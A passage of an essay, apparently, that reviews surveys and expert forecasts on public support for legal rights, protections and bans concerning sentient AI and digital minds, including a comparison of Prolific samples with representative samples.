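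The preference for humans may also be partly learned. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave similar choices to 622 children and adults. Almost all the adults would save one human over 100 dogs, while many children aged five to nine valued a dog's life as much as a human's. If adults acquire the preference from the people around them, it is hard to predict whether extrapolation would preserve it.

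Surveys about digital minds have asked more directly about rights. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, found in 2021 that 37% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI. Forecasters had expected about 15%. In 2023 the figure was 38%, and 71% thought sentient AIs deserved respect. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a 2025 poll of 353 people who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 38% wanted limited rights for some very advanced AIs, 34% wanted none for any AI, and 8% thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans.

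Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that 66% of a representative sample of 1,099 Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI. An electorate with these views might never have to decide whether to count digital minds as human, because it would stop anyone from making them.

Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Only 57% of them supported the ban, although Prolific had also described its sample as representative. The gap is a reason for caution about *Humans first*, which recruited participants online in a similar way.

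The median forecast of the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* was that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds existed ten years after the first one appeared. They expected half of citizens to support basic protection from harm, but only 30% to support civil rights beyond that. If a vote on standing divided people in the same way, digital minds would gain protection long before they gained a say. To gain a say, they would need the extrapolated majority to be much more generous than the actual one.
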